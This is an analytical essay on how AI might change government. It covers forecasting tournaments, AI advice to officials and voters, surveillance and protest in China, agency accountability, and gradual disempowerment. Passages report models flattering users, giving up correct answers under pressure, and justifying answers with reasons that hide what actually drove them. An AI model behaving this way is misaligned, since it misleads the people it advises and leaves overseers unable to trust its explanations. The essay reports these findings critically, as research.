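American intelligence agencies could have bought better forecasts well before AI supplied them. After they wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, their research fund, IARPA, began looking for ways to improve predictions. From 2011 to 2015 it paid university teams to compete at forecasting the answers to about 500 questions, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone by a certain date.

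The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which later gave rise to the firm Good Judgment. They recruited thousands of volunteers, gave some about an hour of training in probability, put some in teams, and gave more weight to the forecasts of people with good records. In the first year their forecasts beat the average of an ordinary crowd by about 60%, and after two years IARPA stopped funding the other teams. The best 2% of volunteers became the first superforecasters. Mellers and her colleagues found that these people could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away.

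The project also beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts by about a third on questions that both groups answered, even though the analysts could read secret reports. Part of that advantage probably came from how the project combined its forecasts. Still, the agencies had learned that a cheap method improved their predictions.

American intelligence agencies made little use of scored forecasts. Their analysts' prediction market closed in 2020, and researchers who interviewed officials blamed bureaucratic obstacles more than inaccurate forecasts. A directive requires American analysts to use standard phrases, so that "likely" means a chance of 55% to 80%, but it doesn't require their agencies to score the forecasts. A manager who introduces scoring risks learning that her senior analysts are no better than her junior ones, and she gains little if they turn out to be excellent. In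 Britain, officials from dozens of departments joined an internal forecasting site, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020.

### When people get advice from a machine

Good advice can still lead to bad decisions if people use it badly. The judges who overrode their risk scores mostly made their decisions worse. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI and similarly found that, on average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI at a task, its help improved their work, but when the AI was better, their involvement tended to make the results worse than the AI's alone.

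A forecasting study of 991 people had more hopeful results. Those given a strong AI assistant made predictions 24–28% more accurate than those given a weaker one. The researchers tested two versions of the stronger assistant, one that gave careful advice and one that was deliberately overconfident, and both helped. Perhaps even the overconfident one supplied useful facts and made people think harder. The study is reassuring about the accuracy of AI-assisted forecasts, but less so about whether people can tell a good adviser from a bad one.

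In a trial in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave randomly chosen small-business owners access to an AI adviser based on GPT-4 through WhatsApp. On average, it did not measurably change their revenue or profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, and the difference in results came from which suggestions they chose to carry out. If officials are like business owners in this respect, AI advice may help strong departments more than weak ones.

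Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) asked participants, including 1,345 Dutch civil servants, to decide whether a teacher should lose a contract. Participants saw a prediction of the teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert. In an earlier round, members of the public were more likely to follow a negative prediction if the teacher was from an ethnic minority. The civil servants showed no such pattern, but they took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, when Dutch officials would have been wary of both algorithms and discrimination. The decisions were also hypothetical.

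Experiments with human advice give some idea of how elected leaders respond to it. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) invited a random selection of Brazilian mayors to a session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Their towns became ten percentage points more likely to send such letters. The advice was cheap to follow and raised money. Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues looked at 30 American cities that had tested small changes to their own letters and messages. The cities adopted the changes in only 27% of cases, and stronger evidence did little to raise the rate. Cities were much more likely to keep a change to a letter they already sent, because sending it was already part of somebody's job.

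People also find reasons to reject forecasts that threaten their plans. Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, a cause on which his own movement is spending heavily. They answered 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was outside what such systems are good at, and admitted that he had dismissed them the first time they seriously challenged his views. He may be right about the question, but a minister could use the same argument to reject almost any forecast that threatened a favourite project.

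### Helping a group agree

Politicians often need to know what a divided public could accept, which a forecast doesn't show. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published a study of the "Habermas Machine", a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people could reach agreement through fair discussion. About 5,700 people in Britain took part in the research, mostly in groups of about five.

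Each group member first wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted several statements for the whole group. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used those rankings in a simulated election to choose a winner. The members wrote criticisms of the winning statement, and the system produced a revised version in the same way. Human mediators also wrote statements from the same opinions, and participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. The groups were less divided afterwards, and the revised statements gave noticeable weight to the minority's criticisms.

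The human mediators were ordinary participants who earned a bonus for writing popular statements, so the study does not show that the machine would beat a professional. Group members never spoke to one another, and nobody checked whether their opinions rested on facts. People can also agree on a statement without agreeing on a policy. For example, most groups would accept "Public services need more money, fairly raised", but they would disagree about which tax to raise.

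Later projects tried to involve whole towns. In early 2025 the county around Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents for ideas for its next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of the city's population, suggested ideas or voted on other people's, and an AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted and summarised the results. More than 2,000 ideas won approval from at least 80% of those who voted on them. That was useful to know because American politics gives the impression that people agree on little. But the participants had chosen to take part, and they could approve ideas without giving up others to pay for them, whereas the county would have to choose.

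### Flattery and political slant

Language models tend to agree with the person they are talking to. Companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like answers that match their own views. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2023 that several leading AI assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and sometimes gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the update had made it overly flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions.

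Users do not reliably notice milder flattery. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed people's conduct about 50% more often than other people did, even when that conduct involved deceiving someone. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal quarrel with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up, and they trusted that model more. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in 2025 that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion. A flattering second opinion would add little for a head of government, who already has plenty of people who agree with him.

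The experiments on flattery used members of the public, and an experienced minister may be more suspicious of praise. But she would also have to notice when her own question invites a one-sided answer. If she asks why her plan will work, even an honest adviser will give her reasons to think it will. She would learn more by asking for the best case against it, or by saying that the plan came from the opposition.

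Political slant is easier to see, at least when people look for it. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to rate models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly every model leaned left. The models seemed less slanted when told to be neutral. The study measured perceived slant, and an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone with mistaken beliefs.

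A chatbot's political slant can also change people's decisions. Jillian Fisher and colleagues gave about 300 people a chatbot that leaned left, leaned right or did neither, and asked them to divide a city's spare money between schools, welfare, police and veterans as if they were mayor. People moved towards the chatbot's politics even when they held opposing views, though those who knew more about AI moved less.

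Shulman's AI adviser would help voters as well as ministers, but the first tests of AI advice for voters went badly. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots invented voters, each with views taken from a particular party's positions. More than half the time, the chatbots recommended one of the same two parties, one on the far right and one on the left, whatever the voter believed. Dutch voters already had websites that matched them to parties better, using a simple questionnaire.

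In foreign policy, the slant can depend on which country the model is advising. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, tested seven models on 400 scenarios. The models often recommended that Russia and China act less forcefully than the United States and Britain in comparable situations. Those models are now old, but an official could test a new one in a few minutes by asking the same question with the countries' names swapped.

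### Decisions that governments make only once

The scores described so far all come from questions whose answers can be checked, but a minister who closes the schools never sees what would have happened if they had stayed open.

An accurate answer to a conditional question can mislead officials. If a minister asks whether more people will die of a disease if the government closes schools, the true answer is probably yes, because governments close schools when a disease is already spreading fast. A forecaster could earn an excellent score for that answer, but a minister who read it as advice would keep the schools open when closing them might save lives. Better forecasting does not remove this difficulty, because the minister wanted to know what effect closing schools would have, which is a different question.

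AI systems also did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025. Experts interviewed for an Astral Codex Ten article in November 2026 thought that AI still trailed the best human forecasters. It might help to ask an AI for the probability of many combinations of circumstances, such as how fast a disease is spreading and how full the hospitals are, and then compare cases that differ only in whether schools close. Asking a human panel for a thousand such estimates would be too tedious. The comparison could still mislead if the list of circumstances left out something that matters.

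The institute is using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations, to check whether AI can do this at all. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and see what would have happened otherwise. Success in the game would show that a model can distinguish cause from coincidence in a world with fixed rules. It would be much weaker evidence about a real economy, where people change their behaviour when they learn of a policy.

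Good advice can also make an adviser's record look worse, because a warning that leads a government to prevent a disaster will look like a false alarm. Hurricane forecasters don't have this problem, because officials can't change a storm's course. The problem would be serious for an AI adviser that was good at persuading people to prevent disasters.

Governments could still score more forecasts than they do. Most proposals contain checkable predictions, such as the cost, the completion date and the number of people who will apply. Before signing its contracts, the British ministry that reformed the probation service could have asked a few independent forecasters, human or AI, to estimate the benefits. It could have checked their answers within a few years. An adviser who had repeatedly been right about such things would deserve more trust on the parts of a proposal that can't be checked,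 although this also depends on how far ahead the adviser is forecasting. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks that people still have an advantage over AI in forecasting years ahead.

For some policies, a trial can show what would have happened otherwise, as the lottery did for smartcards in Andhra Pradesh. But a state can't join a war or leave a currency in only half its districts, so on such questions a minister has to judge the adviser mainly by its reasons.

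## Who benefits when a state becomes more capable

Better records and tools can help citizens or hurt them, depending on who directs the state. Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh got more money to poor workers, while the Dutch population register helped the German occupiers find Jews to deport. Anyone who expects AI to make governments more competent therefore also has to ask what keeps a competent government acting in its citizens' interests.

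### The narrow corridor

Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson gave an influential answer in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They call the state Leviathan, as Thomas Hobbes did in 1651, after the sea monster. Without a Leviathan, nobody stops the strong from preying on the weak. A despotic Leviathan keeps order, but people cannot restrain it. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that freedom needs both a strong state and a strong society, meaning people who can organise, complain and throw a government out. On a graph of the state's power against society's, free countries lie in a narrow band where the two are roughly in balance.

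Inside the corridor, the state and society push each other to grow. A government that takes on health insurance gives doctors and patients a reason to organise and watch it, and they then demand more of it. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay where she is. Citizens usually benefit when the state gains power and society keeps up, but if only the state gains power, the country may leave the corridor without anyone changing a law. The theory is easier to apply to the past than to the future, because nobody has a good measure of society's power or knows where the edges of the corridor are.

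Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that AI as capable as human experts could make a government either too powerful or too weak. A government could use it to watch everyone and enforce every rule. Alternatively, companies, criminals and ordinary people could get it first and use it to hide money and invent identities. Billions of AI agents might also generate more activity than officials could follow. The government would then lose its ability to tax and regulate, which is close to what Vaintrob fears from late adoption.

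Of the parts of government that AI could change, individual decisions are the closest to the citizen. Many laws work tolerably only because officials enforce them loosely. In 2022, for example, the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. If AI made every small offence visible, governments would have to either rewrite such laws or enforce them more strictly than anyone intended.

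Better software could also make enforcement fairer. The American tax authority audits many low-paid workers who claim a certain tax credit, partly because its old software can check only simple returns. Black single mothers bear a disproportionate share of these audits. A more capable system could check the complicated returns of the rich, if the authority chose to do so. But punishment cannot deter an AI official, and if many agencies use the same model, they will all make the same mistakes.

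The structure of agencies would change too. AI agents might fill the posts that people hold now, or one large system might do all of an agency's work, copying itself as needed. Bullock and colleagues think concentrated control may be the most important danger here, because a few people could direct work that used to need the cooperation of thousands.

Elections and consultations would change as well. Some researchers have proposed a "digital twin" for each citizen, a model that learns her opinions and votes for her on questions she has no time to study. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a twin might be a reasonable proxy if it represented her correctly 99% of the time. But if the errors lean in one direction, they could decide many votes, because moving one voter in a hundred from one side to the other changes the margin by two percentage points.

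The paper's remedies include technology that protects privacy, human oversight of AI officials, and small experiments before large ones. It contains no measurements and does not say which way out of the corridor is more likely. A state could leave in both ways at once if its government gained great power over ordinary people while depending on the few companies that supplied its AI.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

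The best measurements of what AI does for an overbearing state come from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used a database built from news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. It matched these with nearly three million government contracts to see when police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms.

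When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of this software in the next quarter. Something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both, so the researchers used the weather to check. When people elsewhere in China are protesting, thunder or rain affects whether local people come out too, but police don't buy software because of the weather. Unrest that the weather helped to cause led to more purchases too. Police in these places also bought more cameras. Departments that had bought the software later hired fewer officers and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs.

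It was harder to find out whether the software prevented unrest, because police bought it where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how places with more and less of it responded to weather that favours protest. Leaving out the other terms, their estimate was

change in unrest = (0.92 − 0.23 × AI) × weather

with everything in standard deviations from the average. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to protest raised unrest by 0.92. In one with a standard deviation more AI, it raised unrest by only 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither, to any clear extent, did AI bought by public bodies such as schools and hospitals. The result therefore does not simply reflect local governments that like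 new technology.

Although the weather varied by chance, AI purchases did not, so police forces that were quick to buy AI may also have been better at suppressing protest in other ways. The reduction was statistically significant at the 5% level in two of the four versions of the analysis, and only at the 10% level in the others. News reports are also an imperfect measure, since a force that kept protests out of the news would appear to have prevented them. Beraja and colleagues respond that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors would probably treat differently.

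The firms benefited too. Within two years of its first security contract from a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for shops and other private customers. Contracts bring money, and sometimes access to government data that firms can use to train other products. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting, but exporting was rare, with only 176 export deals found among 7,837 firms. Repression helped to pay for innovation, which gave the police better tools. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

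### Surveillance in place of concessions

In a country without free elections, the threat of unrest is one of the few things that make rulers share money and power. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu examined what happens when surveillance weakens that threat. A ruler who cannot tell which citizens are dangerous has to keep everyone fairly content, for instance with schools and clinics. If surveillance identifies the few serious opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

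Xu tested this on Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. Compared with counties that did not yet have the systems, those that did spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Like the telegraph studies, this comparison assumes that the counties would otherwise have followed similar trends. It also cannot show whether officials cut services because they no longer needed to please residents or because security spending left less money for them.

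A government that surveils its people still needs to make concessions when millions of them share a grievance. In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities protested against nearly three years of pandemic restrictions, some of them holding up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government dropped most of the rules (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*). The economic damage from the restrictions had also given it reason to drop them. The authorities still detained or put pressure on some of the protesters afterwards.

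### What a dictator can learn from AI

Rulers who punish people for bringing bad news seldom hear it. AI might help by drawing on sources that frightened subordinates do not control, and China's fight against air pollution is an example of how this can work. Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2022) found that when the government replaced local officials' pollution readings with automatic monitors that reported directly to Beijing, recorded levels of small particles immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Since the air had not suddenly become worse, officials must have been under-reporting. The monitors made cheating harder, though some officials still tried. In Xi'an, they stuffed cotton gauze into the monitors, and a court convicted them.

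Rulers want to know what people think as well as physical facts such as pollution levels. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI will make people's opinions harder to learn. In a democracy, people harmed by a biased algorithm can complain, sue or vote, which helps to correct it. In an autocracy, people hide their opinions, so the algorithm learns from censored posts and pretended loyalty. It then repeats the ruler's own assumptions, which seem more authoritative because they come from a machine. MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized* quotes the essay's claim that AI undermines autocracies "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies".

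Anastasopoulos and Lian add that local officials also distort the data. When Beijing demands stability they report too little trouble, and when it demands vigilance they report too much. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the health codes on bank customers' phones red, marking them as infection risks, to stop them travelling to protest about their frozen savings. Anyone who later studied the health data would have seen a false cluster of infection risks.

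They also emphasise false alarms. Suppose a program looks for 100 real opponents among a million people, catches 99 of them, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a hundred people flagged will be an opponent. Questioning them all creates new grievances, and raising the threshold for flagging someone lets more real opponents through. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic", but a lower rate of false alarms would change it.

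| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number flagged by mistake | Opponents caught | Share of the list who are opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

A better program could therefore make the problem much smaller, but it would need many examples of real opponents to learn from, and opponents change their behaviour to avoid notice. A ruthless government may also not mind questioning 10,000 people. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is already good at recognising someone the police are looking for, which is often enough for repression.

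*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical study, suggests another way AI might help dictators. In its model, repression makes losing power more dangerous for the dictator, so he chooses loyal advisers over competent ones, and they let him make disastrous decisions. An AI adviser could remove that trade-off by being both loyal and competent, but it would not make him more willing to hear that his war will fail. On the evidence so far, AI helps an autocrat most in learning about physical facts and known individuals, and least in learning what his people really think.

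### Making agencies easier to inspect

Democracies have the opposite difficulty, because the public often can't see what its government knows. Complex problems require expert agencies, but judges, legislators and citizens can't easily follow what experts do. Nicholas Caputo, a law professor, calls this the "capability-accountability trap" in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote a Supreme Court decision on deferring to agencies, admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

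American law has dealt with this by requiring agencies to give reasons and keep records, and these requirements have accumulated. The government's recent change to its limit on fine particles in the air, a single number, took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. In Caputo's account, the Supreme Court has responded by making government simpler. In June 2026 it ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. That makes it clearer who is responsible but weakens the agencies' expertise.

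Caputo thinks AI could make agencies' complex decisions understandable without making the agencies simple. A court could ask a model which assumptions the new limit depends on and how the limit would change if one of them were wrong. Agencies would use AI to deal with the comments, and their overseers would use it to examine the resulting decision.

He proposes three legal rules for agencies that use AI. Agencies would have to publish a file on every system, recording its purpose, its tests and the version in use. If an update in effect changed the rule an agency applies, the agency would have to go through the legal procedure again. For example, a benefits office could not treat a new model as routine maintenance if it refused claims the old one would have accepted. Courts would also give more weight to decisions by agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard. One audit could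 cover thousands of decisions, which is much cheaper than reviewing each one.

No government has tried the whole scheme. One difficulty is that a model's explanation may not be its real reason. When Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always "A", the models became more likely to answer "A" to the next question, and justified that answer with arguments that never mentioned the pattern. Caputo's earlier paper, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), points out that American law requires an agency to give its true reasons, not ones it made up afterwards. He hopes that methods for examining the inside of a model will eventually provide a better check than courts have on human officials. Until they do, auditing a system's decisions is more useful than relying on its explanations.

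Overseers also sometimes understand a problem but lack the power to fix it. Australian tribunal members saw what was wrong with Robodebt years before it ended, but their rulings did not bind the department. A published file would have helped mainly because journalists and other claimants could have read it. Agencies with something to hide will resist publication, and Schneier on Security's *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (2025) predicts that governments will use AI first where there is least public oversight. Caputo's scheme could raise capacity and accountability together, but only in a country whose courts and legislature can already make agencies disclose information.

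### Advisers nobody can check

The people who are supposed to do the checking may also come to rely on AI. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, draws this warning from Chinese history. Emperors had the final word on everything but received more documents than one person could read, so the officials who handled the documents gained much of the real power. In the third century BCE, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court, called it a horse, and had the officials who contradicted him prosecuted, after which nobody corrected him. Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who began as messengers came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Ming emperors received each document with a suggested reply attached and usually approved the reply.

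Niu sees a modern counterpart to each. Models flatter their users, search tools select the documents that a minister's summary draws on, and fluent drafts are easier to sign than to replace. Checking a draft properly means redoing the work it was meant to save. The minister still makes the decision, but from options that a person or an AI system has already narrowed.

Earlier evidence partly supports this. Officials who reviewed Consult's work seldom changed the themes it had already ticked. But American judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain people, and Senegal's tax inspectors carried out fewer of the audits the computer chose than of those they chose themselves. The judges and inspectors had independent knowledge of their cases, while a minister who reads only a summary has much less basis for disagreeing with it.

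Niu also tests the idea statistically with data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. If digital administration hides failures, countries that put more of their services online should have fewer publicly known AI failures. Niu examines whether a country's score on a United Nations index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, predicts whether a public database recorded any AI incidents there the following year. The analysis compares each country with itself over time and allows for a steady trend.

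A rise of 0.1 in the index was associated with a ten-percentage-point fall in the chance that the database recorded an incident. This estimate is significant only at the 10% level, so the data are also compatible with no relationship. A second estimate, using a different statistical method, is significant at the 5% level. But that method has to leave out the four countries whose outcome was the same every year, and the usual significance tests are unreliable with only six countries. Among country-years with incidents, the index did not predict how many there were.

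The data have deeper problems. The United Nations publishes the index only every two years, so the 80 observations rest on about 40 separate measurements. The database also includes private companies' failures, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and putting tax forms online would be unlikely to conceal those. A straight-line trend also poorly describes years in which chatbots suddenly spread to hundreds of millions of people.

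Even with a precise estimate, a quiet record could mean either that officials are hiding failures or that they are preventing them, and Niu concedes that the data cannot distinguish between the two. Niu calls the exercise a plausibility probe, which is generous, since the result would barely change a sceptic's mind. The better evidence is that Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal both lasted for years in countries with excellent digital services. These cases eventually came to light, however, and nobody knows how many similar governments caught their mistakes early. In both countries, government lawyers had given clear warnings, so the people in charge were not simply misled by a filtered record.

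Niu's remedies are worth considering whatever the statistics show. A system that prepares a briefing should record which documents it found and left out. Anyone approving a serious decision should have to look at some of the evidence first, and each recommendation should come with the best case against it. Niu also wants a safety team with the power to delay a system's release. These steps take time, which governments buy AI to save, so officials would need to reserve them for decisions that are hard to reverse.

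### States that no longer need their citizens

All these safeguards assume that citizens have some power over the state. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that much of this power comes from the state's need for people, who pay taxes from their work and serve as soldiers, police and clerks. A state that treats them too badly faces strikes, tax evasion, desertion and officials who quietly refuse orders. Bullock and colleagues cite related research by Sam van Noort, who argues that large industrial workforces made democracy more likely because they could organise more easily and were harder to suppress.

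If AI does most of the work, citizens' leverage over the state shrinks, because revenue would come from the companies that own the AI, and machines could guard buildings and process claims. Without anyone planning a coup, a government might sensibly automate one office after another, court the companies that provide its revenue, and have less reason each year to listen to everyone else. Citizens might still vote, but AI could also shape the news they read and the advice they get about voting. Kulveit and colleagues worry that changes in the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another, so that people could not rely on one of the three to correct the others.

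States that live on oil are the nearest comparison, because they also get money without needing much of their citizens' labour. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that oil had not generally made them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only from the 1970s, when governments took over the oil from foreign companies and began to keep most of the profit. If they are right, the effect of oil depends largely on who receives the income. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

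Work has never guaranteed good treatment either. Migrants do most of the work in several Gulf states and have few rights, while citizens do much less and receive generous benefits but have little say in government. Politicians in democracies court pensioners because they vote, even though they no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and that no country has yet tested whether voters keep their influence when almost nobody's work is needed. Oil states are an imperfect test, because even they have always needed people to guard the wells.
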